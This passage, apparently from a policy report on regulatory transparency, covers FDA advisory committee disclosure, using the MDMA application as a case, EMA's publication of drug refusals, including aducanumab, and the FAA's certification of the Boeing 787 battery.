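The guidance still lets a company keep a summary of its data private by showing that release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm", a test the Supreme Court dropped in *Argus Leader*. The FDA's other argument is less dated. Companies know that a committee will discuss these summaries openly, and they present much of the material themselves, so they can hardly claim to be keeping it private.

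### How the FDA and the company settle redactions

About 55 business days, or eleven weeks, before the meeting, the FDA tells the company that a committee will discuss its product. If the company wants to withhold information, it submits complete and redacted versions of its briefing document 42 business days before the meeting and explains each deletion in detail. The FDA replies by day 34 and, after a few days of discussion, gives its final decision on day 28. The company can then remove any passage it does not want published.

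The FDA's own document goes through a shorter process. Between days 21 and 14 before the meeting, the company receives the public version. It has until day 9 to object to releasing particular information, and the FDA decides by day 7. If the company still disagrees, it can go to court. The FDA then withholds the disputed passages and may postpone the meeting, which is a disadvantage for a company that wants quick approval.

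Companies that ask for no redactions can submit their document on day 22, which gives them four more weeks to write it. Lykos Therapeutics, the company behind the MDMA application described below, took this option. Its 145-page *Sponsor Briefing Document* (2024) is marked "available for public release" on the cover.

The formal rules on pre-disclosure notice don't apply to committee documents, because nobody has requested the records, but the FDA describes its timetable as at least as generous as those rules. Covington's client asked for similar protection for rejection letters. The FDA has offered it for committee documents since at least 2008, so advance notice is clearly workable, though eleven weeks of preparation for every rejection letter would be a heavy burden.

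### Conflicts of interest and closed sessions

Committee members report their financial interests to the FDA before a meeting. If a member has a conflict but the FDA needs that person's expertise, it can grant a waiver. A federal statute requires the FDA to post the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. An official also reads a conflict-of-interest statement aloud when the meeting opens. In its *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to grant voting members almost no waivers.

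Other industry ties are harder to see. A study described in RAPS's *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties to pharma-backed advocacy* found that at some meetings more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had connections to groups with active industry ties. *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* (Fattorini, 2025) reports that in 2025 Makary restricted drug company employees from serving on committees except where a statute requires it. In July 2026, FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on a panel that was about to discuss peptides, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

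The FDA can close part of a meeting, for example to discuss trade secrets or someone's medical details, but it rarely closes a whole meeting. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found only two whose topics could not be identified because the meetings were closed.

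### The MDMA application

In December 2023 Lykos asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy) for use alongside psychotherapy in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The two drugs already approved for PTSD often fail to help. The FDA's briefing document (2024) describes in detail the evidence and eight years of argument over it.

Lykos had run two main trials with the same design, with 91 people in the first and 104 in the second. Researchers randomly assigned participants to MDMA or an inactive placebo. Everyone had three sessions on the drug or placebo with therapists present, and further therapy before and after. At 18 weeks, assessors scored each person's symptoms on a standard PTSD scale. In the first trial, scores fell by an average of 24.5 points with MDMA and 12.6 with placebo. In the second, they fell by 23.7 and 14.8. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain either gap.

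The FDA's main doubt was about the placebo comparison, which works only if people don't know which treatment they have received. MDMA is hard to mistake for an inactive pill. In a survey after the study, about 90% of those who took MDMA and 75% of those who took placebo guessed correctly which they had received. People who knew they had received the drug may have expected to improve, and people who knew they had not may have been disappointed. FDA staff called this functional unblinding and wrote that nobody could measure how much it had affected the results.

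The FDA had raised this problem at a private meeting in 2016, when it asked Lykos to disguise the placebo and suggested using a low dose of MDMA or niacin, a vitamin with noticeable physical effects. The company replied that low doses had made a few earlier participants more anxious and that niacin might worsen PTSD symptoms. In March 2017 the FDA declined to endorse the trial design. That July it agreed to a revised version, after accepting a plan for independent assessors who would not know which treatment anyone had received. Outsiders could see that the FDA had warned Lykos and had still agreed to the design.

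The briefing document also listed gaps in the safety data:

- The FDA had told Lykos to record effects associated with drug abuse, but the trials left out those that seemed pleasant or neutral, such as euphoria.
- Researchers did not collect liver tests in the two main trials, and the evidence on heart rhythm was incomplete.
- About a quarter of participants dropped out before the long-term follow-up. Of those who took part, 20 reported using illicit MDMA in the meantime.

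Readers could not tell from any of this what the FDA would decide. FDA staff also wrote that both trials were positive, that the improvement was "clinically meaningful", and that it seemed to last for at least several months. The document opened with a disclaimer that the views of individual reviewers might not be the agency's final position.

The two-day rule left little time to react, but Public Citizen was citing the document by June 1, 2024, three days before the meeting. It argued in its comments that the average benefit in the two trials barely reached, or fell short of, the 10 points that the FDA and Lykos had accepted as meaningful. According to the FDA, though, the two sides had agreed on 10 points as the mark of a response in an individual patient, which is not the same as an average difference between two groups. Such errors or disputes can at least come out in public before the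 decision.

The committee met on June 4, with about 1,570 people attending and 32 speakers in the public hearing. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) record four questions for discussion, covering effectiveness, the adequacy of the safety data, the danger to patients while impaired, and the plan for reducing that danger. There were then two votes:

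- Do the available data show that the drug is effective in patients with PTSD? Two members voted yes and nine voted no.
- Do the benefits outweigh the risks, given the safety restrictions the FDA had proposed? One voted yes and ten voted no.

Many of those who voted no on effectiveness cited functional unblinding and participants' expectations. The two who voted yes shared the concern but thought the effects were too large to dismiss. Some members wanted a trial that varied the drug and the therapy separately, since every participant in Lykos's studies had received therapy. Others wanted an independent body, not the company, to train the therapists.

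The FDA rejected the application in August 2024 and asked for another large trial. The public had learned about the case in stages:

| Date | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The FDA had accepted the application and aimed to decide by August 11 |
| May 8, 2024 | The date of the meeting, and how to send comments |
| By June 1, 2024 | The FDA's analysis, the company's case and the draft questions |
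| June 4, 2024 | The experts' discussion and votes |
| August 9, 2024 | The rejection and the request for a new trial, as announced by Lykos |
| September 2025 | The text of the rejection letter |

The first date comes from HMP Global Learning Network, and the second from the FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2024). The FDA normally publishes an official transcript ten to twelve weeks after a meeting, which in this case meant after both the decision and its August deadline, though anyone could watch the meeting online.

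Outsiders already had the agency's detailed criticism, and the numbers behind it, from the committee's briefing document. Without the committee, they would have had to rely mainly on the company's description of the rejection for about a year. They still needed the letter to learn which objections the FDA finally treated as decisive.

### What the FDA posts after approval

The FDA publishes much more about the drugs it approves. Section 505(l) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as Congress amended it in 2007, requires the agency to post an "action package" of its review documents online. If no earlier approved drug contained the same active ingredient, the FDA must post the package within 30 days of approval. For other drugs, the 30 days begin only when the agency receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA must post the package's summary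 review within 48 hours of approval unless it needs redaction.

The summary review covers the conclusions of all the specialists who examined the drug. It must describe any critical disagreements with the company or within the FDA's team, and how officials resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with the review must say so in a separate document. Neither the reviewer nor a manager may alter a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it. The package also identifies the staff who took part in the decision, if they consent. It excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

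These rules address a common objection to publication, that officials will hide their doubts if outsiders can read them. The statute requires staff to record disagreements, and managers can't remove them later. Staff could still soften their views in the first draft.

Approval packages also include papers that the FDA otherwise keeps private. Ulrich and Lurie (2025) point out in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* that the agency releases minutes of its meetings with a company only in these packages. Doctors can read the doubts about a drug before they prescribe it, and rival companies can learn what satisfied the FDA. But the FDA publishes the package too late for outsiders to influence its decision, and it publishes none for drugs it turned down, such as MDMA.

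The FDA can also use an approval package to explain why it overruled its advisers, but it usually doesn't, according to researchers whose work RAPS described. They singled out one exception, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it. In the medical review, staff answered the committee's concerns in a "response and rebuttal" section. The researchers want the FDA to do this regularly, which seems a modest request, since officials who override a vote must already have their reasons.

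### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval's team compared the committees' votes with what the FDA later did. They took the votes from the official minutes of 18 committees and the decisions from FDA records, company announcements and the trade press. After excluding ties, votes replaced at a later meeting, and a few cases they could not classify, they had 298 votes on new drugs, new uses, safety measures and withdrawals. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%. Two earlier studies of different periods found agreement of 78% and 72%.

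The figures for new drugs depend a great deal on when one counts:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed as of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had gone against only eight of 66 negative votes. The last column, which journalists often quote, gives the impression that the FDA overrules a third of them, but many companies resubmitted their applications later, and the evidence may have improved in the meantime. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

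Even so, the FDA held a second advisory committee vote on only eight new drugs. For six of them, the committee changed its vote from no to yes. The agency also approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before it had trial results that its advisers had recommended waiting for.

An agreement rate of 88% doesn't measure the committees' influence. Daval's team acknowledge that advisers may persuade officials or simply predict their decisions. The FDA might also organize a meeting in a way that favors the outcome it wants, since it writes the questions and one of the two main briefing documents. In the MDMA case, members had read the agency's doubts about blinding before they voted on whether the drug worked, and their stated reasons were largely the same as the agency's. They may have reached that view independently, since the weakness was obvious, but we can't tell from the vote.

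### Who decides whether to hold a meeting

RAPS reported that the FDA has complete discretion over whether to consult a committee on drugs and biologics. It has used committees less and less. Daval's team counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Over half of the new drugs approved in 2010 had gone before a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. The pandemic explains little of this decline, because the FDA held meetings online. Meetings take a lot of work, and the agency may have become more selective about when to hold them.

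This discretion is the main weakness of committees as a form of disclosure. The openness rules apply only once officials decide to hold a meeting, so officials can avoid an awkward public discussion by not calling one. Researchers have therefore asked the FDA to publish its criteria for calling meetings, which would at least let outsiders tell when the agency departed from them. Public Citizen has also asked the FDA to release briefing documents five to seven business days before a meeting instead of two.

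In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes him as calling meetings on individual drugs "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He preferred to ask advisers questions that affect a whole class of drugs, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. He thought the meetings on individual drugs were useful mainly because they let the public see how the FDA worked, and that the newly published rejection letters made them redundant.

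The FDA was already holding fewer committee meetings, with seven since January 2025 against 22 in the same period a year before. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Travere Therapeutics announced that September that the FDA no longer wanted a committee's advice on a kidney drug. Makary had meanwhile set up panels of experts he had picked himself. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, complained that the public could not see the materials in advance or comment at the panel on hormone therapy. In 2022, however, Makary had called it "a slap in the face to science" for the FDA to bypass its vaccine committee.

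Tidmarsh was right about the workload, and a discussion of trial outcomes could well help several companies at once. His claim that rejection letters can substitute for advisory committee meetings is much weaker. Lurie, the former FDA official who had studied the letters, replied that the FDA writes a letter to explain a decision it has made, but holds a meeting to get advice before deciding. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, Public Citizen's newsletter, adds that the letters contain only the FDA's thinking. Outside experts may also ask questions that neither the company nor the agency had considered. The FDA also writes no rejection letter for a drug it approves the first time.

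Robert Califf, twice FDA Commissioner, once suggested a middle position in which committees could discuss products without voting on them. This would preserve the briefing documents and public debate while exposing officials to fewer headlines about overruling their advisers. Public Citizen wants to keep the votes, or even hold more. A vote gives outsiders a clear result to compare with the FDA's decision. Without one, the agency could more easily describe a divided discussion as support.

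Fattorini noted in October 2025 that Tidmarsh had backed away from his remarks, and Tidmarsh soon left the agency. By the following summer, committees were again voting on individual products. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that in July 2026 one committee voted nine to three against recommending Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the next day voted ten to three for Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice.

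The advisory committee meeting on Capricor's therapy took place a year late. An FDA official had canceled one planned for July 2025, and the agency then rejected the therapy and published the rejection letter. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that a committee could have weighed the evidence in a calmer setting. BioSpace described the eventual meeting as chaotic and contentious. The FDA's briefing document said the therapy had missed its main goals, and the company disputed this in public before the agency made its next decision.

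On September 30, the FDA (2026) called advisory committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began recruiting new members across the country. In November, Liu reported that the rejection letters had apparently stopped appearing, so Tidmarsh's proposed substitute was no longer reliable either. The officials behind these policies also keep changing. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Diamantas would leave on December 4 and that Sara Brenner would replace him. Brenner must meet the 30-day deadline for approval packages, but the agency still decides whether to call a committee.

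## How the European Medicines Agency publishes refusals

The European Union has required its officials to publish drug refusals and the reasons for them since November 2005. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, also publishes its findings on many drugs that companies withdraw before a final decision. In the United States, a new FDA commissioner can start or stop the publication of rejection letters.

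### What the law requires

A company that wants a single approval for the whole EU applies to EMA. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), made up of experts from national regulators, assesses the evidence and gives an opinion for or against approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the binding decision.

Article 12(3) of Regulation 726/2004 requires information about all refusals, and the reasons for them, to be public. Under Article 11, a company that withdraws an application must tell EMA why, and EMA must publish the reason and its assessment report, with confidential commercial information removed. The assessment report is an EMA committee's own analysis of the evidence. If the committee recommends approval, the published version includes the views of any members who disagreed.

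Article 12(3) does not mention an assessment report. When EMA decided to publish full reports on refused drugs too, EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, objected that a short summary would satisfy the law. In its *Overview of comments received on the reflection paper* (2007), EMA conceded that the article did not expressly require the report, but argued that the report would exist anyway, that the agency would remove commercial secrets from it, and that the public already got such reports on approved and withdrawn drugs. EMA is therefore legally required to give reasons for a refusal, but it publishes the full report as a matter of policy.

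The EU is now replacing the whole regulation. The European Commission proposed its repeal in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Negotiators had settled the content of the new laws by March 2026, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. Pharma Focus Europe's *EU Council Publishes Final 2026 Pharma Package* (2026) gave autumn 2026 as the target for final adoption, and EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028. The 2004 duties should therefore apply for now, but they will outlast the transition only if the new regulation repeats them.

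### From the committee's opinion to the full report

Each month EMA lists the new medicines it is reviewing, with each one's active ingredient and the type of illness it would treat, so outsiders can follow an application from an early stage. The FDA is not allowed to reveal even that much unless the application is already public.

The committee meets monthly, usually from Monday to Thursday. If it recommends refusal, EMA publishes a summary that Friday, in plain language and question-and-answer form, with the main reasons. The company has 15 days after receiving the opinion to ask for a re-examination, and EMA then adds a note to the summary. When the committee has finished its second look, a new summary replaces the first. EMA (2025), the agency's guide to its own publications, sets out the rest of the timetable:

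| Document | After a refusal | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language summary | Friday after the committee's meeting | Friday after the committee's next meeting |
| Company's withdrawal letter | None | With the summary |
| Full assessment report | About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision | Within 3 months of the letter |
| Company's clinical study reports | About 2 months after the Commission's decision | About 5 months after the letter |

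The withdrawal report EMA publishes is the last one the committee adopted, so if a company withdraws its application before the committee has adopted any, EMA has none to publish. A company that expects problems can therefore avoid the full report by withdrawing early enough, but EMA still publishes a summary and the company's withdrawal letter.

Before publication, the company can comment on the summary and ask EMA to remove confidential material from the full report. EMA decides whether to remove it. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, wanted a panel led by EMA's lawyers to settle disagreements. EMA answered that it would apply its existing principles on redaction through internal rules.

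The two trade associations differed on how much could be secret. PhRMA argued that the committee's views on an application might sometimes contain confidential information. EFPIA suggested that EMA should state that the committee's opinion, and the reasons for it, were not confidential. In the United States, Covington's lawyers still argue that the FDA's reasoning cannot be separated from the applicant's secrets. EFPIA, the main European association, had conceded most of that point by 2007, and the remaining dispute was over the details of the data.

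PhRMA also asked EMA not to publish a negative opinion until any re-examination was over, because earlier publication would harm a company that eventually won. EMA refused, pointing out that it had published summaries of negative opinions since April 2001. The concern was reasonable, and EFPIA gave the example of rivastigmine, which received a negative opinion in 2005 and a positive one in 2006. EMA's website went on listing the first without mentioning the second. That is a reason to keep the website up to date rather than to delay publication, and EMA agreed to update its summaries after a re-examination.

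### Policy 0070 and the companies' trial reports

An assessment report gives the regulator's reading of the trials. Checking that reading requires the company's own reports, which EMA publishes under a separate policy, Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014. The policy covers applications for new medicines from January 2015, whatever the outcome. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the published documents: the company's overview and summary of its clinical evidence, the report on each study, and appendices with the study protocol, the statistical methods and a blank copy of the form used to record each patient's data. Readers must log in and accept terms of use.

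The company prepares the redactions. It must anonymize the reports so that nobody can identify patients or trial staff, and justify each deletion it proposes for commercial reasons. EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. It reviews the proposals and sends back recommendations, and the company submits a revised version for publication. For new applications, the company must send its proposals no later than 30 days after the committee's opinion, EMA's review takes up to 84 days, and publication is due by day 120 (Quigley, 2024, *Clinical data publication*).

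The first reports appeared in October 2016, and in the first year EMA published 54 application files on 50 medicines. Britain's departure from the EU then forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam. Allen & Overy's *European Medicines Agency suspends clinical data publication* explains that the agency expected to lose more staff than it had first thought, and started no new publication procedures from August 2018. EMA resumed publication for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and for medicines with new active ingredients in September 2023. Covington & Burling's *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (2024) describes a further expansion to applications submitted from April 2025, including those that end in refusal or withdrawal. The expansion does not cover generics or biosimilars (near-copies of biologic drugs), according to Quigley's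 slides.

The interruption left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures. *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024) describes the two options EMA considered. The first was to work through the backlog by date or by priority, which would take a lot of staff time and might still leave people waiting for the reports they wanted. The second, which EMA proposed, was to publish a set of reports when someone asked for it.

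When it was short of staff, EMA kept publishing its reasons for refusals but published less of the companies' data. The legal duty to publish the reasons probably helped, since an agency can suspend its own policy but not a regulation. Workload is another explanation, since a refusal summary may be two pages long, whereas officials have to check large sets of trial reports for patients' identities and commercial secrets before publishing them.

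### The PTC and MSD rulings

People can also ask for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to the Freedom of Information Act. In November 2015 EMA decided to release, with some redactions, a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics on a human medicine and toxicology reports from MSD Animal Health on a veterinary one. It had already approved both products. The companies sued, arguing that reports of this kind were entirely confidential.

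They lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In autumn 2019 the Advocate General, who advises the court but cannot bind it, sided with them and recommended a general presumption of confidentiality, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020), a Danish law firm's note. The judges disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarizes the two rulings of January 22, 2020:

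- An agency may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but it does not have to. It can always examine each document individually, as EMA had done.
- A company that objects must explain how release could "specifically and actually" damage its commercial interests. It has to identify the passages and describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data. A general warning that rivals might misuse them is not enough.
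- The company must do this before the agency decides. Judges assess the decision on what the agency knew at the time, so PTC's and MSD's later witness statements came too late.

For some years after a medicine is approved, makers of generic drugs cannot rely on the original company's data. PTC and MSD also argued that releasing the reports during that period would undermine EMA's decisions on generics. The court answered that those decisions would be separate from the one on the original medicine, which EMA had already made when the request arrived.

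Seven months earlier, the US Supreme Court had moved in the opposite direction in *Argus Leader*, ending the competitive-harm test. The European test is closer to what Justice Breyer wanted, and it resembles the page-by-page justification that Lenarczyk and her co-authors propose for the FDA's letters.

The rulings protect an agency that chooses to release documents, but a more cautious agency could still apply a presumption of confidentiality. The rulings also concerned approved products. A company that still hopes to sell a refused drug might be able to show more specific harm from disclosure, although it would face the same burden of proof.

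### Aducanumab

In December 2021, EMA's committee recommended refusing Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm). The FDA had overruled its advisers and approved the drug six months earlier.

Biogen had run two main trials with over 3,000 patients in the early stages of the disease, comparing a low and a high dose with a placebo. Researchers measured the change in symptoms over 78 weeks on a standard dementia scale. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, both trials ended early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Biogen's case then depended on analyses it made after the trials ended, which gave inconsistent results. The drug did clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA accepted this as a reasonable sign of future benefit and required Biogen to confirm it in a later trial.

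Biogen was the first to report bad news from Europe. On November 17, 2021, in Biogen's *Update on Regulatory Review of Aducanumab in the European Union* (2021), it announced that the committee had taken a "negative trend vote", an informal indication of how the formal vote would go. The formal opinion followed on December 16. The next day the agency published EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Aduhelm (aducanumab)* (2021), a two-page summary with these reasons:

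- Nobody had established that removing amyloid made patients better.
- The main trials conflicted and did not show overall that the drug worked.
- Some patients' brain scans showed signs of swelling or bleeding, and it was unclear whether doctors could monitor and manage this in ordinary practice.

Biogen published its own announcement that day, *Update on Regulatory Submission for Aducanumab in the European Union* (2021). The company reported the negative opinion, said it would ask for a re-examination, and promised to address the committee's "grounds for refusal" without saying what they were. It mentioned brain swelling and bleeding only in the standard safety information for American patients. Investors and families could also turn to a Reuters story, *EU regulator rejects Biogen's Alzheimer's drug* (Aripaka and Roy, 2021), which reported both EMA's doubts about whether the drug worked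 and Biogen's plan to seek a re-examination.

Biogen withdrew the application on April 20, 2022, before the re-examination had finished. Biogen's *Update on Regulatory Submission for Aducanumab in the European Union* (2022), published two days later, explains that the committee had indicated the data would not be enough for a positive opinion. It adds, "We stand by the safety and efficacy of aducanumab". EMA's page on the drug, *Aduhelm*, reports the same explanation from Biogen's withdrawal letter, repeats the reasons for the negative opinion, and records that EMA still thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

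Biogen's statements were accurate but incomplete, much like the press releases in Lurie's study of FDA letters. The company could avoid a formal refusal by the Commission by withdrawing its application, but the committee's reasons would still become public. Under the FDA's practice before 2025, the public would have had only the company's account of an abandoned application. The European record had a weakness too, because EMA published its conclusions but in 2022 routinely released the trial reports behind them only for COVID-19 medicines.

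McConaghie and Brizmohun (2022) reported in *Another Blow To Aduhelm As Biogen Withdraws EU Filing* that Biogen had indicated it might apply again if the evidence changed. In January 2024 Biogen dropped Aduhelm altogether, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or efficacy, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*.

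### Has publication deterred or harmed companies?

The evidence that publication harms companies consists mostly of predictions. In the 2007 consultation, PhRMA warned that publishing confidential information could irreversibly harm a company. EMA's record of the industry's objections includes no measurements of lost sales, copied research or abandoned applications. PTC and MSD had strong reason to document the harm they feared, but the court found that neither had explained it properly or identified the passages that would cause it. They may have prepared their cases badly, so the finding doesn't prove that release was harmless.

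Share prices are also little help in measuring the effect of EMA's explanations. Aripaka and Roy reported that Biogen's shares fell 4.2% before the market opened on the day EMA published its reasons. But Biogen announced the refusal the same day, and a refusal is bad news in itself, so it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of the fall, if any, EMA's explanation caused.

Companies still apply to EMA in large numbers even though it publishes refusals. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* reports that the agency recommended 104 medicines for approval that year, two decades after the duty to publish refusals took effect. This figure doesn't show how many companies chose not to apply, and most would probably accept some bad publicity to reach a market as large as the EU. A better test would be whether, among drugs submitted to the FDA, the share also submitted to EMA changed after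 November 2005.

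## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 787 battery

Aviation regulators often publish the special safety rules for a new airliner years before they approve it. They publish much less of the evidence that the aircraft meets those rules. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the public learned what that evidence was only after two batteries had failed in service and accident investigators had reviewed the certification file.

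### How the FAA certifies a design

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA establish the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. The manufacturer then writes a certification plan, which sets out its means of compliance, such as tests or calculations. Once the FAA has approved the plan, the manufacturer and its suppliers carry it out, and the FAA decides whether the results show compliance.

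Much of the evidence on systems critical to safe flight is in a safety assessment. The manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail, estimates how likely and how serious each failure is, and shows that the design makes the worst ones extremely rare. Under the guidelines Boeing used for the 787, the probability of a failure that could destroy the aircraft had to be below one in a billion per flight hour. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report on one of the 787 failures by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the process. Boeing applied for certification in March 2003 and received it in August 2011.

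The standard rules don't fit every design, and the FAA can adjust them in three ways:

- It issues a special condition when a design has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover. *14 CFR Part 11*, the FAA's regulation on how it makes rules, defines this as a regulation for one particular aircraft design.
- It grants an exemption, which releases a manufacturer from a rule.
- It makes a finding of equivalent safety when a design does not literally comply with a rule but has other features that compensate.

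### Which records are public

| Record | Contents | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate data sheet | The approved design's main details and the rules it had to meet | Yes, online |
| Special condition | The extra rule and the reasons for it | Yes, in the Federal Register |
| Exemption | The FAA's decision to waive a rule | Yes |
| Equivalent safety memo | Why the compensating features are good enough | Yes, online |
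| Issue paper | The FAA's and the manufacturer's positions on a difficult question | Only after the FAA closes it, and with redactions |
| Test reports and safety assessments | The evidence of compliance | Not routinely |

The FAA keeps the data sheets up to date. When a certificate is transferred, the agency's order *Type Certification* (2023) requires staff to submit a new sheet for posting within 30 days.

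The equivalent safety memo is the most informative public record because the FAA explains a technical judgment in it. *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), another FAA order, tells staff to describe the compensating features and explain how they achieve the rule's intended level of safety. Staff must leave out proprietary information and get the memo approved before the FAA issues the certificate.

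The FAA uses issue papers, which are more private, to settle significant questions with the manufacturer, such as whether an unusual test is acceptable. A complete paper records the issue, the FAA's position, the manufacturer's reply and the conclusion. While a paper is open, the FAA treats it as internal deliberation and withholds it under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA may release a closed paper, but officials must first consult the manufacturer to ensure that the redactions are "to the applicant's satisfaction". That wording comes close to giving the manufacturer a veto, whereas at the European Medicines Agency officials make the final decision on redactions. However, the FAA's wording comes from an internal order, which can't override the agency's duties under the Freedom of Information Act.

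Even a closed issue paper may not show how the two sides reached agreement. If either side changes its position significantly, staff keep only the latest position in the paper and note where to find the old one. The FDA, by contrast, must describe critical disagreements in the summary review that it publishes after approving a drug.

The FAA can release engineering data for some old designs. After Congress passed a law on the subject in 2012, the agency adopted an order on releasing data for certificates that it determines to be abandoned. The order doesn't help anyone who wants to check an airliner in current production.

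### When the manufacturer's staff make the findings

Federal law lets the FAA delegate testing, inspection and related work to qualified people outside the agency. In 2005 the FAA set up a program for delegating to whole organizations, and Boeing joined in August 2009. Under the program, Boeing's engineers can act for the FAA as "authorized representatives" and decide whether certain tests or reports comply with the rules, but only the FAA can issue the type certificate.

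Delegation brings in engineers who know the aircraft well, and the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part itself. But it blurs the distinction between a company's data and a regulator's finding. When a Boeing engineer accepts a supplier's test on the FAA's behalf, the finding is officially the government's, but a company employee has made it from the company's confidential material. The 1969 hearing aid ruling concerned a government agency's own tests, so it would be hard to extend to a finding made inside the manufacturer.

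### The battery rules and the pilots' warnings

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The plane would have two of the same model, a main battery and one to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. It decided its existing rules were inadequate and set out its concerns in an issue paper in March 2006.

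The FAA published those concerns on April 30, 2007, in its proposal, *Special Conditions* (2007). It invited comments until June 14 and promised to put every comment in a public file, along with a summary of any substantive contact between its staff and outsiders about the proposal.

The notice was frank about the danger. Phone manufacturers and the electric vehicle industry had already had safety problems with lithium-ion batteries. These were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a rise in temperature and pressure that sustains itself, and some contained a flammable liquid that could feed a fire. The FAA proposed nine requirements. The second was that the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure." Others required Boeing to:

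- keep the cells at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging;
- prevent explosive or toxic gases from building up in hazardous quantities;
- protect the structure and essential systems from the heat of a short circuit, including one in a single cell;
- control charging automatically to prevent overheating and overcharging.

Only the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, commented. It supported the proposal provided the FAA addressed its concerns, and attached the agency's 2006 study of lithium-ion cells. In that study, a fairly small fire could heat a cell enough to make it spray its flammable liquid, and fully charged cells also gave off sparks. The union wanted the FAA to ensure that gases could not enter the cabin and that crews had a way to put out a battery fire. It later added by email that the priority should be to prevent fires, because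 a fire from these batteries was unacceptable in any situation. It also asked what would happen if the automatic disconnection from the charger failed.

The FAA answered each point but did not change the conditions. In the final text, also titled *Special Conditions* (2007) and published that October, it replied that the conditions already limited dangerous gases everywhere on the aircraft and that their "rigid requirements" were intended to prevent battery fires. The FAA does not always seek comments before issuing special conditions. In June 2007, it issued those for lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 777-300ER as a final rule and invited comments at the same time.

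The pilots could argue about what the battery had to achieve, but the notice did not describe how Boeing would prove that the battery achieved it. Boeing's supplier had run the most important test in November 2006, five months before the FAA published the proposal.

### Two failures in ten days

On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. A mechanic found heavy smoke and two small flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. The 183 passengers had already left, but one firefighter received minor injuries. The aircraft had been delivered less than three weeks earlier and had flown for 169 hours.

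On January 16 the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 during a flight within Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American fleet the same day with an emergency order, which it later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013). Regulators in other countries also grounded the 787.

Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (release gas or liquid under pressure) about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the chance of even one failure in that time was about 1 in 200. Two failures amount to about one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they show that the prediction was far too low.

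### What the NTSB found in the safety assessment

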